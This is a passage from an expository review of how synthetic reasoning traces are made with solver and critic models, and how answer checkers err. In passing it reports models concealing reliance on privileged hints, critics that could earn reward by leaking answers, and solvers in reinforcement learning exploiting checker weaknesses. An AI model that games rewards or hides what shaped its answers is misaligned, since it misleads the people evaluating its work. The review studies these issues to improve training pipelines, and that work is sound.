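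2. **Identify**, $r_0 \leftarrow \pi(q)$. The target model sees only the question. It lists the sub-questions it will have to settle and sketches a strategy, but the prompt forbids it to answer yet. This plan begins the trace $\tau$.
3. **Critique**, $(g_i, c_i) \leftarrow \kappa(q, \tau, A)$. The critic reads the question, the trace so far and its own restatement of the document. It returns one hint $g_i$ with one tag $c_i$. CONTINUE means stay on the current path, INSIGHT adds the most valuable missing idea, CORRECT points out a specific flaw, and CONCLUDE means the reasoning is sufficient.
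4. If the tag is CONCLUDE, the loop ends and the algorithm goes to step 7.
5. **Continue**, $r_i \leftarrow \pi(q, \tau, g_i)$. The target model writes the next stretch of reasoning from the question, the trace and the hint. It sees neither the document nor the restatement.
6. The program appends $r_i$ to the trace and never changes what is already there. It returns to step 3 unless it has used up its $N$ rounds.
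7. **Conclude**, $a \leftarrow \pi(q, \tau)$. The target model writes the final answer from the question and the trace alone.

Suppose the question is what a price of 50 becomes after it rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, and the document is a worked solution. The target model plans to find the price after each change. The critic returns CONTINUE, and the model writes that the price rises to 60 and then falls back to 50. The critic returns CORRECT, with a hint to check which price the second percentage applies to. The model adds that the second percentage applies to 60, so the fall is 12 and the price is 48. The critic returns CONCLUDE, and the model answers 48. The trace keeps the mistake and its correction but not the hint.

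The target model writes every step, so the text stays close to what it would produce anyway. Chen and colleagues chose the design partly for this reason. The match isn't exact because the model writes these steps with hints it won't have after training. The mismatch is largest where a hint made the most difference, which is also where the model most needs to learn.

The critic reads the full document only in step 1 and works from its restatement after that. If the restatement drops an exception to a legal rule, later hints are unlikely to recover it. The algorithm doesn't compare the final answer with the document. If the rounds run out while the critic still finds a flaw, the model writes its answer anyway.

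Another critic, a judge that can read the document, does that checking afterwards. It compares the candidate answers to each question, some from this method and others written from the question alone by teacher models or the target model. It selects one answer as preferred and one as rejected, so a trace from the guided loop can lose to an unguided one. The target model then trains on these pairs through direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The finished large model averages 78.5 across the benchmarks, against 73.0 for the Qwen model it started from, but the gain comes from several training stages combined and can't be credited to these traces.

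### What a reference adds to a critic

Both pipelines use informed critics, and there is fairly good evidence that a reference improves judgment. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven open models to choose the better of two answers on five datasets where humans had already chosen. Without a reference, the models agreed with the humans 73.7% of the time under Shi and colleagues' own prompt. With a reference answer by GPT-4o, a stronger model, and instructions on how to use it, agreement rose to 79.1%. The instructions mattered a great deal, since an earlier prompt that supplied the same references with little guidance reached only 74.0%. The tasks were mostly following instructions and summarising, so the size of the gain may not carry over to long mathematical traces.

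A critic can also disregard the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judge models to grade strictly against the reference they were given. On SciQ, a set of science questions, random replacements cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, the model behind ReasonMed's verifier and ranker, fell from 92.7% to 35.1%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The judges often rejected answers that plainly matched the reference because the reference conflicted with the models' stored knowledge.

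In a training pipeline, ignoring an absurd reference might be useful. The danger is that the critic may disbelieve a correct reference, such as an unusual medical fact, and rely on its own opinion when it needs the reference. Lee and colleagues tested false references, so their evidence for this case is indirect. More plausible false references also did less damage, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on SciQ from 84.7% to 69.1%.

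How much a reference helps a critic that gives feedback depends on whether the critic could have worked out the answer itself. Cupiał and colleagues measured the solver's success rate, averaged over ten attempts, with and without a reference for the critic. On Linguini, a set of language puzzles, giving the critic the answer raised the rate from 15.1% to 33.1%. On Omni-MATH, the rate rose from 42.8% to 47.5%, and the full solution did no better than the answer alone. On programming problems, where the critic could already see test results, a reference solution raised the rate only from 54.7% to 55.6%.

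Part of such a gain can come from the critic giving the answer away. Cupiał and colleagues used a judge model to look for feedback that made the problem trivial, with one solver and two of the datasets. The judge flagged at most 5% of messages, and the fewest when the critic had no reference. But a run of ten attempts can include nine messages. If each had an independent 5% chance of leaking the answer, 37% of nine-message runs would contain at least one leak.

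A critic with access to the correct answer reveals information about it even if it only marks attempts right or wrong. On a question with five options, once four have been marked wrong, the solver can select the fifth without solving the problem. A pipeline that lets such a critic reject attempts until one passes will therefore collect some traces that reached the answer by elimination.

Developers often try to hide the leak by changing the wording. *Critic-CoT* (2024) gave its critic hints, such as that every step was correct, told it not to mention them, and used another prompt to delete phrases like "reference solution". *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) counted words such as "hint" and "secret" in text by a model that had seen privileged information. The share of traces with such words rose during training, and a penalty reduced it only modestly. In *IdeaAnchor*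 (2026), a model wrote research ideas with a reference in its prompt and mentioned the reference in every output, until the researchers presented the reference as the model's own expertise.

Removing the word "hint" doesn't remove the hint's influence. A model that has been given the verdict may cite a plausible reason that it would not have produced otherwise, and no list of forbidden words will detect that. Grounded Critique restricts the flow of information more effectively by showing the writer only a short hint, but nothing in the algorithm stops the critic from putting the document's conclusion into that hint. A blind critic has no answer key to leak, but it can still give away an answer if it solves the problem itself, and its verdicts are limited by its own competence in the subject.

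### Training a critic

Most of these pipelines prompt an ordinary model to act as the critic. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a critic, starting with imitation. They had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model criticise solutions to mathematics problems, discarded critiques with wrong verdicts or signs of a leaked solution, and fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter models on about 10,000 of the remaining critiques.

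Training made the critics much better at judging solutions but hardly more useful for improving them. With Qwen2.5-14B, verdict accuracy on solutions to AIME 2025 competition problems rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the solver revised its work using the critiques, its accuracy was only 15.0%, compared with 14.4% before any criticism. Tang and colleagues found that the critics often reached the right verdict through superficial reasoning, and that their advice was vague or merely restated what the problem required.

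They therefore continued with reinforcement learning and two rewards. Let $c$ be 1 if the solver's answer matches the reference answer $a$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\hat c$ be the critic's verdict in the same form. The reward for a right verdict is

$$R_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat c = c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the critic correctly rejects a wrong solution, the solver reads the feedback and writes $m$ revised solutions with answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$. The reward for useful feedback is the share of them that are right:

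$$R_r = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[y_i = a] & \text{if } c = \hat c = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The critic's total reward is $R_j + \lambda R_r$, where λ sets the weight of useful feedback. Tang and colleagues used eight revisions. With λ at 1, the reward for a correct rejection is 1.375 if three of the revisions are right and 1 if none are. Because generating the revisions takes a lot of compute, the researchers trained with λ at 0 for 600 steps and then at 1 for another 300.

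The table gives the solver's accuracy after one round of criticism and revision, with critics built from Qwen2.5-14B.

| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic training | 14.5 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Imitation only | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Imitation, then the verdict reward throughout | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Imitation, then the verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

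Rewarding the critic for useful feedback adds 1.3 to 2.1 points over the same amount of training on verdicts alone. Most of the improvement comes from the verdict reward, perhaps because a critic that learns to find errors reliably also has something specific to report.

Both rewards depend only on final answers, so a critic gets no reward for objecting to a false step in a solution with the right answer. The critic's surest way to get the feedback reward is to solve the problem and tell the solver the answer. Tang and colleagues screened leaked solutions out of the imitation data, but the reward formula does not penalize them.

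*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trained a single small model to solve problems and give a verdict on each of its own steps. For the first stage of training, GPT-5 judged each step of 10,000 attempts. Xu and colleagues dropped malformed examples and those where GPT-5's verdict on the final answer disagreed with an answer checker, which left 5,056. The reinforcement learning that followed also rewarded only the verdict on the final answer, so the verdicts on earlier steps improve only insofar as they help the model get the final verdict right.

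In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a critic to judge how genuine a trace looks, not whether it is correct. Because some teachers hide their reasoning, a generator from the Qwen family reads a conversation and the teacher's answer, then writes a trace that could have led to that answer, in the style of Qwen's own traces. The critic learns to distinguish real Qwen traces from generated ones by training on 10,000 pairs, each with one of both kinds.

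Wang first used a critic smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred training steps, it had learned to tell real traces from generated ones by superficial cues. It scored well even on pairs it hadn't trained on, but the generator could learn nothing from its judgments. Wang then made the critic at least as large as the generator, and stopped the critic's initial training once it rated the real trace 0.2 more probable than the generated one, instead of making the gap as wide as possible.

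The two models then trained against each other for five rounds of 5,000 traces. Traces that fooled the critic became new training examples for it, and the others became preference pairs for the generator. A separate judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, estimated the probability that each trace was genuine. The average for the generator's traces rose from 0.54 to 0.68, compared with 0.66 for real traces. When the critic picked the best of four candidates, the average was 0.82. The selected imitations scored higher than real traces, which suggests that the critic and the judge both favour an idealised version of the style.

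Wang trained one student on 5,000 programming examples with the original traces of Claude Fable 5, and another on the same answers with generated traces. The student trained on generated traces scored higher on two sets of short programming tasks, with 68.3% against 64.6% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% against 52.4% on MBPP+. The HumanEval+ difference is six of 164 problems, from a single training run of each student. The score of the student trained on original traces also swung between 33.5% and 66.5% during training. Wang trained no student on generated traces without the critic's selection, so the critic's own contribution is unknown.

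A smaller model can sometimes judge a larger one, contrary to Wang's conclusion. Tang and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter critic improved QwQ-32B's majority vote on AIME 2025 by 1.5 points by filtering out solutions it judged wrong. In Cupiał and colleagues' experiments, the best critic for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on Omni-MATH was a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. Wang's critic more likely failed because of what it had to learn than because of its size. It only had to tell two sources of text apart, and a few telltale phrases can be enough for that. Tang and colleagues' critic had to predict whether an answer was right, which writing style seldom reveals.

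## Whether separate roles beat plain sampling and filtering

A pipeline with a solver, a critic and a thinker makes at least three model calls for each finished trace. A developer could instead use those calls to sample more attempts from one good model and keep the ones with correct answers. Separate roles are worth having only if they do better than this sampling and filtering.

A fair comparison holds four things equal. Both methods should start from the same questions, because clearer or harder questions can improve the training data whichever model answers them. The models that write the traces should be equally strong. In ReasonMed, for example, OpenAI's o1 wrote the traces for difficult questions, and plain samples from o1 might have taught the student just as much. Both methods should use the same amount of computation, including computation for criticism and failed attempts. The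 students should train on the same number of tokens, since a longer trace gives a student more text to learn from. If a system keeps its separate roles when it answers test questions, it should use no more computation on them than the other system.

The computing budget is a demanding condition. Suppose an attempt costs $s$ tokens and passes the answer checker with probability $p$. Plain sampling then costs $s/p$ tokens per kept trace on average. If a critic and a thinker add $c$ and $t$ tokens to every attempt and raise the chance of passing to $q$, the pipeline costs $(s+c+t)/q$ per kept trace. It is cheaper only if

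$$\frac{q}{p} > \frac{s+c+t}{s}$$

If all three calls are equally long, the pipeline has to more than triple the solver's pass rate to beat plain sampling on correct traces per unit of compute. This is feasible if the solver is right 1% of the time, but impossible if it is already right more than a third of the time. On easier problems, the extra compute is worthwhile only if the separate roles produce better traces.

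### One model or several on the same budget

There is a theoretical reason to expect little from splitting up the work. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything in a single model's context, and $M$ the messages that one model would pass to another. Since $M$ is computed from $C$, it can't contain more information about the answer:

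$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

A predictor that has $C$ can generate the message itself and then do whatever the second model would have done with it, so its lowest achievable error is no higher than the second model's.

This argument holds for ideal predictors, but a real model may overlook something in a long context, and a short message from another model can then help. The argument also doesn't cover an informed critic, which has a reference answer that was never in the solver's context.

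Tran and Kiela compared a single model with five multi-agent designs under equal limits on reasoning tokens, using questions that require several linked facts. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single model was either the best or statistically tied with the best. With 500 tokens, for example, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for a debate between models and 37.6% for a planner with a chain of workers. With 100 tokens, the debate beat the single model by 37.0% to 29.0%, but that is too few tokens for much reasoning. The experiments scored only the answers and did not test the value of the text as training data.

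### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested self-critique on problems where a program can check any proposed solution. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each of four kinds. In Game of 24, it had to write an arithmetic expression that equals 24, and in graph colouring, it had to colour points so that linked points have different colours. In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to rearrange stacked blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with disguised names. The table gives the percentage solved, with up to 15 rounds of feedback.

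| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 criticises itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Checking program reports only right or wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Checking program names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| 15 fresh guesses, checking program picks | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 fresh guesses, checking program picks | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

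Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks. In graph colouring, this was mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings when Stechly and colleagues tested its verdicts separately, so the loop discarded good solutions and went on to worse ones. On the same three tasks, 25 fresh guesses with a reliable checker beat every kind of written feedback. They need not use more tokens than 15 rounds of feedback, because each round's prompt repeats the whole history.

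Blocksworld is a real exception. Self-critique helped there, and naming the first faulty move solved 87% of the problems, well above 25 guesses.

Without a checker, taking the most common of 15 answers solved 6%, 14%, 42% and 4% of the problems, about the same as one attempt. Even with a checker, 15 guesses solved only 28% of the Game of 24 problems. If every guess had a 5% chance of being right on every problem, 15 guesses would have solved about twice as many, so some problems were presumably nearly hopeless for GPT-4. An answer key is close to a reliable checker, so these results favour plain sampling in a mathematics pipeline that has one, except on problems where every sample fails.

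### Training the roles together

GPT-4 had no special training as a critic. Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *MALT*, trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B as a generator, a verifier and a refiner, which correspond to solver, critic and thinker. They used no stronger teacher. The method works as follows:

1. The generator writes three attempts at each question, the verifier writes three critiques of each attempt, and the refiner writes three revisions from each critique. That gives 27 final answers.
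2. A revision scores 1 if its answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. A critique's value is the average score of its three revisions, and an attempt's value is the average of its three critiques.
3. Outputs with a value above 0.5 count as good examples, and each model is fine-tuned on the good examples for its role.
4. The verifier and refiner also train on pairs of good and bad outputs, through direct preference optimisation.

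A wrong attempt can count as good under this rule if the refiner usually repairs it. The table shows accuracy when each system takes a majority vote over three answers.

| System | MATH | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 52.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 |
| One model with STaR-style fine-tuning | 54.0 | 78.75 | 84.75 |
| Three roles with STaR-style fine-tuning | 53.75 | 76.0 | 86.75 |
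| MALT | 57.25 | 81.5 | 90.5 |

With fine-tuning alone, three roles did no better overall than one model. MALT did better only after training on preference pairs, which the single model in the table didn't receive, so its advantage may come from that training rather than from the separate roles. Motwani and colleagues partly answer this objection by reporting that preference training didn't improve the Llama generator. But with a smaller Qwen model, preference training of the generator alone raised GSM8K accuracy from 61.75% to 68.75%, more than half the way to MALT's 74.5%.

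With voting, MALT makes nine calls per question, while a single model makes three. Without voting, MALT makes three calls and the single fine-tuned model makes one, but both scored 52.25% on MATH.

In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models without an answer key. Three copies of a model answered each of 500 problems, read summaries of one another's answers and answered again. The majority answer at the end of this debate was treated as correct. Each generator then trained only on its own first answers that matched the majority. Each critic trained on its own sequences of answers that ended with the majority answer, including some that began with a different one.

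Their most useful comparison is between these specialised models and copies of one fine-tuned model in the same debate. On MATH, specialisation raised accuracy from 56.8% to 60.6% with GPT-3.5, from 56.8% to 58.8% with Phi-3, from 19.2% to 22.5% with Mistral and from 52.4% to 57.4% with Llama 3. The standard errors are about two points, so no single difference is decisive, but all four favour specialisation, by an average of 3.5 points. Without the debate, the single fine-tuned model scored 5.0 points lower on average. The extra computation at answer time therefore contributed at least as much as the specialisation.

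The specialised models also kept improving for longer. Phi-3 reached 66.0% after five rounds of training, while the single model peaked after one round and then declined. Subramaniam and colleagues attribute this to more varied answers. Their method requires training and running six models, which they acknowledge takes far more resources.

### Writing traces for one student

Both of these systems still need several models to answer a question. For a pipeline that produces training data, it matters more whether the roles' text can improve a single student. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 4.8% over the untrained student from training single models on debates among five copies of a larger model. Plain fine-tuning on the debate traces gave inconsistent gains, and adding more traces didn't help. Gains were consistent only with reinforcement learning that scored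 individual steps. The main baselines were the untrained student and the debate itself, so training on the larger model's ordinary correct solutions might have helped as much.

*AgenticMath* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini for every role. The model scored existing mathematics problems, rephrased the best ones, reviewed and revised the new wording for up to three rounds, solved the problems and scored the solutions. Much of the criticism therefore concerned the questions, not the traces. The researchers added these stages one at a time and trained Mistral-7B on each version of the data.

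| Training data | Examples | Average over six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original GSM8K and MATH data | 15,000 | 18.0 |
| With solutions by GPT-4o-mini | 30,000 | 34.7 |
| With filtering of the problems | 29,000 | 34.9 |
| With rephrased problems | 30,000 | 35.2 |
| With review and revision | 30,000 | 35.6 |
| With final scoring of problems and solutions | 30,000 | 35.8 |

GPT-4o-mini's solutions and the doubled number of examples together account for 16.7 of the 17.8 points gained. All the later stages add 1.1 points, which may be chance. In a separate test, a looser problem filter gave a score of 33.4, which is 1.3 points below no filter. A looser filter changes the data less than the stricter one, so its score should have fallen between those for no filter and the stricter filter.

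*Learning from Contrasts* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a critic can improve the traces themselves. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model first explores each problem by Monte Carlo tree search, which returns most often to the branches that look promising. The pipeline then pairs the shortest correct path with a worse one, either a longer correct path or a wrong one. The wrong paths that the search visited most are most likely to be chosen, because they show where the model is confidently mistaken. A stronger model, gpt-5-mini, compares the two paths, finds the step where they diverge and explains what went wrong. It then uses that explanation to write a new trace, which the pipeline keeps if the answer is right.

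The following results are for DeepSeekMath-7B, trained on 30,000 examples each time and averaged over six tests.

| How the traces were made | Average |
|---|---|
| Search, then keep correct paths | 47.7 |
| gpt-5-mini rewrites a correct path on its own | 47.5 |
| gpt-5-mini compares it with a randomly chosen path | 48.3 |
| gpt-5-mini compares it with a path chosen as above | 50.4 |

Rewriting by a stronger model had no effect by itself, but also showing that model a failed path added 2.9 points. Removing the contrast lowered scores by 2.5 points with Llama 3 and 2.2 with Mistral, so the effect isn't limited to one student model. But the comparison doesn't count the computation gpt-5-mini uses for its analysis, and the same number of examples may contain different numbers of tokens.

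The paper's main comparison is less trustworthy. It compares 30,000 contrastive examples (50.4%) with 590,000 filtered ones (48.3%), and the paper describes the main rival methods as rebuilt from the same search attempts. But on all six tests, its scores for two of them, DART-Math and MathFusion, match to the decimal those that *AgenticMath* had taken from earlier publications. New training runs would be unlikely to reproduce those scores exactly, so the rivals were probably trained on different attempts.

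### What changes when the critic is trained

Later experiments confirm that untrained self-critique is weak, even in reasoning models. In *Double-Checker*, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 produced informative critiques of their own solutions 0% and 8.5% of the time. Revising those solutions raised their AIME 2024 scores by only 1.6 and 0.8 points.

The researchers then fine-tuned both models on 1,730 examples, many of which contained a solution, a critique and, where necessary, a revision. Much larger models wrote the critiques with information about whether each answer was right. The 7-billion-parameter student's average score on five tests rose from 51.1% to 61.9%, compared with 53.9% after plain fine-tuning on the same problems. The 32-billion-parameter student's average rose from 64.3% to 75.4%, compared with 71.6% after plain fine-tuning.

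Much of the smaller student's average lead over plain fine-tuning comes from one test, GPQA, where it scored 44.4% and plain fine-tuning scored 24.2%. Without GPQA, the lead shrinks from 8.0 to 4.9 points. GPQA questions have four options, so 24.2% is no better than guessing, and part of the gain there may come just from giving a usable answer.

Some of the rest comes from extra computation. On AIME 2024, the smaller student's first answers were right 57.3% of the time, almost the same as after plain fine-tuning (57.1%). Three rounds of critique and revision raised this to about 66%, but they also raised token use from 13,500 to 24,900 per problem. Voting over two ordinary attempts would use about as many tokens, but there is no majority when the two answers differ, so critique may well be the better use of those tokens.

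*MarsRL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as solver, verifier and corrector. The solver and corrector earn a reward for a right answer, and the verifier earns one for a right verdict. Separate rewards matter because, with a single reward for the final answer, the verifier would be rewarded for rejecting a correct solution if the corrector then left it correct.

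| Model and test | Solver alone | With verifier and corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, AIME 2025 | 86.5 | 85.6 |
| After training, AIME 2025 | 91.1 | 93.3 |
| Before training, BeyondAIME | 64.9 | 63.3 |
| After training, BeyondAIME | 70.2 | 73.8 |

Before training, the loop slightly hurt performance, as it did with two other Qwen models, though it helped DeepSeek V3.1. After training, it improved performance. The trained verifier and corrector also helped solvers they hadn't trained with, raising DeepSeek V3.1's score on AIME 2025 from 86.2% to 91.2%. So the negative result for GPT-4 doesn't hold for all critics, since trained critics can help, at least on problems like those they trained on.

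Still, more than half of the total improvement on each test came from a better solver. Training only on the verifier's and corrector's outputs improved the solver more than training on its own attempts did (90.4% against 89.5% on AIME 2025). Learning to find and fix errors seems to help a model solve problems. However, it made the solver's answers longer, at 28,000 tokens instead of 23,000.

### Which gains belong to the roles

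The next table takes the comparison in each study that best isolates the roles and shows which of the four conditions it meets.

| Comparison | Same questions | Equal teachers | Equal computation | Equal training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MALT*: three trained roles or one trained model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Multiagent Finetuning*: specialised models or copies of one | Yes | Yes | Only when answering | No |
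| *AgenticMath*: with or without the later stages | Same sources, new wording | Yes | No | Similar number of examples |
| *Learning from Contrasts*: rewriting with or without a failed path | Yes | Yes | No | Same number of examples |
| *Double-Checker*: critique training or plain fine-tuning | Yes | Roughly | No | No |
| *MarsRL*: trained loop or trained solver alone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, one shared model |

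The largest gain, in *AgenticMath*, came almost entirely from a stronger teacher and more examples. Much of the gain from MALT and the debating models came from extra calls at answer time, and MALT's preference training could have helped a single model too. In the better-controlled comparisons, the roles account for around two to four points: 2.9 from contrasting good and bad paths, 3.5 from specialised debaters, and 2.2 to 3.6 from MarsRL's trained loop. The MarsRL range is an upper limit on the roles' contribution, because the loop uses far more tokens than one attempt by the solver.

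None of these comparisons meets all four conditions. A decisive test would use the pipeline's entire token budget for plain attempts by its strongest model, filter them with the same answer key, and train the same student on an equal number of tokens. Until someone runs this test, the case for separate roles is strongest where plain sampling helps little, either because every attempt fails or because there is no answer key to filter with.

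## What checking the final answer guarantees

A match with the answer key is strong evidence that the answer is right when the solver usually succeeds, but much weaker evidence when the solver usually fails, even if the checker rarely makes mistakes.

### How answer checkers work

A checker first has to find the answer in the trace, usually by looking for a box that the model was instructed to put it in. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH competition problems by up to 10 points.

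The simplest comparison is string matching. The program strips spaces and formatting and compares the two answers character by character, so "0.5" doesn't match "1/2" unless somebody has written a rule for it. A symbolic checker parses both answers as mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal. Some checkers also accept numbers within a small tolerance.

A model can also judge equivalence. It reads the reference answer and the proposed answer, often with the question, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. This lets it match "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

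Two correct programs can look nothing alike, so unit tests check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. Running code can also supply a reference answer in other subjects when one is missing. For example, a model writes a program that calculates the price of a bond, and the program's output becomes the answer the solver must match.

### Measured error rates

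*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on problems from four mathematics training sets and one general science set. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 generated the answers. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the reference, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

| Checker | Right answers rejected, mathematics | Accepted answers that were wrong, mathematics | Right answers rejected, science |
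|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mostly string matching) | 8–22% | 0.5% or less | 65% |
| Qwen-Math (symbolic) | 5–14% | 0.5% or less | 42% |
| Math-Verify (symbolic) | 5–12% | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| Math-Verify, then a trained model for whatever it rejects | 0.4–2.4% | 0.3–2.0% | – |

Nearly every answer that rule-based checkers accept matches the key, but they reject many right answers written in unexpected forms, including 45° where the key had π/4. They reject more right answers as the solver improves, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers. Adding a model as a second checker recovers most of these answers but lets in slightly more wrong ones.

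Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. This figure is not the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers that get rejected, but it shows that a filter can discard many correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) lists differences in language, formatting and notation as the most common causes of these errors.

Checkers can reject correct answers for trivial reasons. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and tested four checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the rewrites. Under the default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, so adding a full stop to an accepted answer could make it fail. Real models produce such variants less evenly than Xin's test did, so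 these percentages are not error rates for a pipeline. Still, two developers who both filtered with Math-Verify may have kept quite different data. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting the extractor, the checker's version and the filtering rule.

Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. One of Xin's checkers allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller. It would therefore accept 10,001 as the number of possible arrangements when the correct number is 10,000.

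Models that judge equivalence tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers. In a test on 500 MATH problems that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. But another model in their review accepted just 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, accepted empty symbols such as a lone bracket 29.5% of the time, while a general Qwen model with 72 billion did so 0.4% of the time. In reinforcement learning, a solver can learn to exploit such a weakness. A solver that only writes traces for a filter isn't trained to do this, though it may still occasionally produce a broken answer that passes.

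Unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because a few inputs cannot cover every possible mistake. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang examined 2,821 such cases from a training run and confirmed that the code was wrong in 47.6% of them. The other cases included correct programs that the extra tests wrongly rejected, tests with inputs that the task did not allow, and programs that ran out of time.

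### Why hard problems yield the dirtiest data

Let *p* be the solver's success rate, *r* the checker's false rejection rate and *f* its false acceptance rate. Out of *N* attempts, *Np* are right, and the checker keeps *Np*(1−*r*) of them. Another *N*(1−*p*) are wrong, and it keeps *N*(1−*p*)*f* of those. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)f}$$

The next table applies this formula to a good checker, with a false rejection rate of 5% and a false acceptance rate of 1%.

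| Solver's success rate | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 2% | 66% |
| 0.5% | 32% |

The checker is the same in every row. On hard problems, the solver produces more wrong attempts that the checker can accept by mistake, and fewer correct ones. Once the solver's success rate falls to about the checker's false acceptance rate, half of the accepted answers are wrong.

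Purity depends much more on the false acceptance rate than on the false rejection rate. At a success rate of 2%, raising the false rejection rate from 5% to 50% lowers the share of accepted answers that are right from 66% to 51%. Cutting the false acceptance rate from 1% to 0.1% instead raises that share from 66% to 95%. A developer who can run more attempts should therefore usually prefer a strict checker to a generous one. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) offers some support from reinforcement learning, using models instead of unit tests to judge programs. Accepting most of the correct programs was not enough to make a judge's rewards useful, though each judge was tested in only one training run.

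The formula also shows why a checker's measured precision, the share of its accepted answers that are right, does not carry over to harder problems. On the hardest of Huang and colleagues' mathematics sets, 98.8% of the answers that Math-Verify accepted were right, and it rejected 12.3% of right answers. If two thirds of the solver's answers to that set were right, the false acceptance rate was about 2%. If a solver were right only 2% of the time, the same error rates would mean that fewer than half of the accepted answers were right.

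Checkers may make more errors on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that a model judging answers without a reference rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. Checking against an answer key is easier, so the gap is probably smaller there, but Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that errors increase with difficulty.

### Sampling until something passes

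Suppose a solver makes 64 attempts at a problem and all of them are wrong. If each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.99^{64}\approx 0.47$$

So in nearly half of such cases, the pipeline would record a problem as solved that the solver never solved.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a fixed program gives the same verdict every time it reads the same wrong answer. A second paper by Xin, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), measured checker errors in nearly 25,000 groups of eight attempts at the same problem. The correlation within groups was 0.53, so eight attempts carried about as much information on the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. Some of this correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between problems. The errors of Zhang's unit tests were also clustered. On tasks that an audit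 before training had flagged as poorly tested, 45.9% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

Correlation between attempts at the same problem affects how false acceptances are spread across problems, but doesn't change their average number. With an average false acceptance rate of 1%, 64 wrong attempts at a problem produce an average of 0.64 false acceptances. If the attempts are independent, 47% of unsolved problems get at least one false acceptance. If the checker instead accepts or rejects all attempts at a problem together, 1% of unsolved problems get 64 each. The second case is easier to fix because a developer can find the few bad problems and drop them.

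Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, derive the same formula for a checker that never rejects a right answer, and prove that the risk rises with the number of attempts needed. A developer has to infer the solver's success rate on a given problem from the attempts. If the first acceptance comes on the sixteenth try, the fifteen failures are evidence that the success rate is low, so the accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. The proof assumes that the false acceptance rate is the same for every problem.

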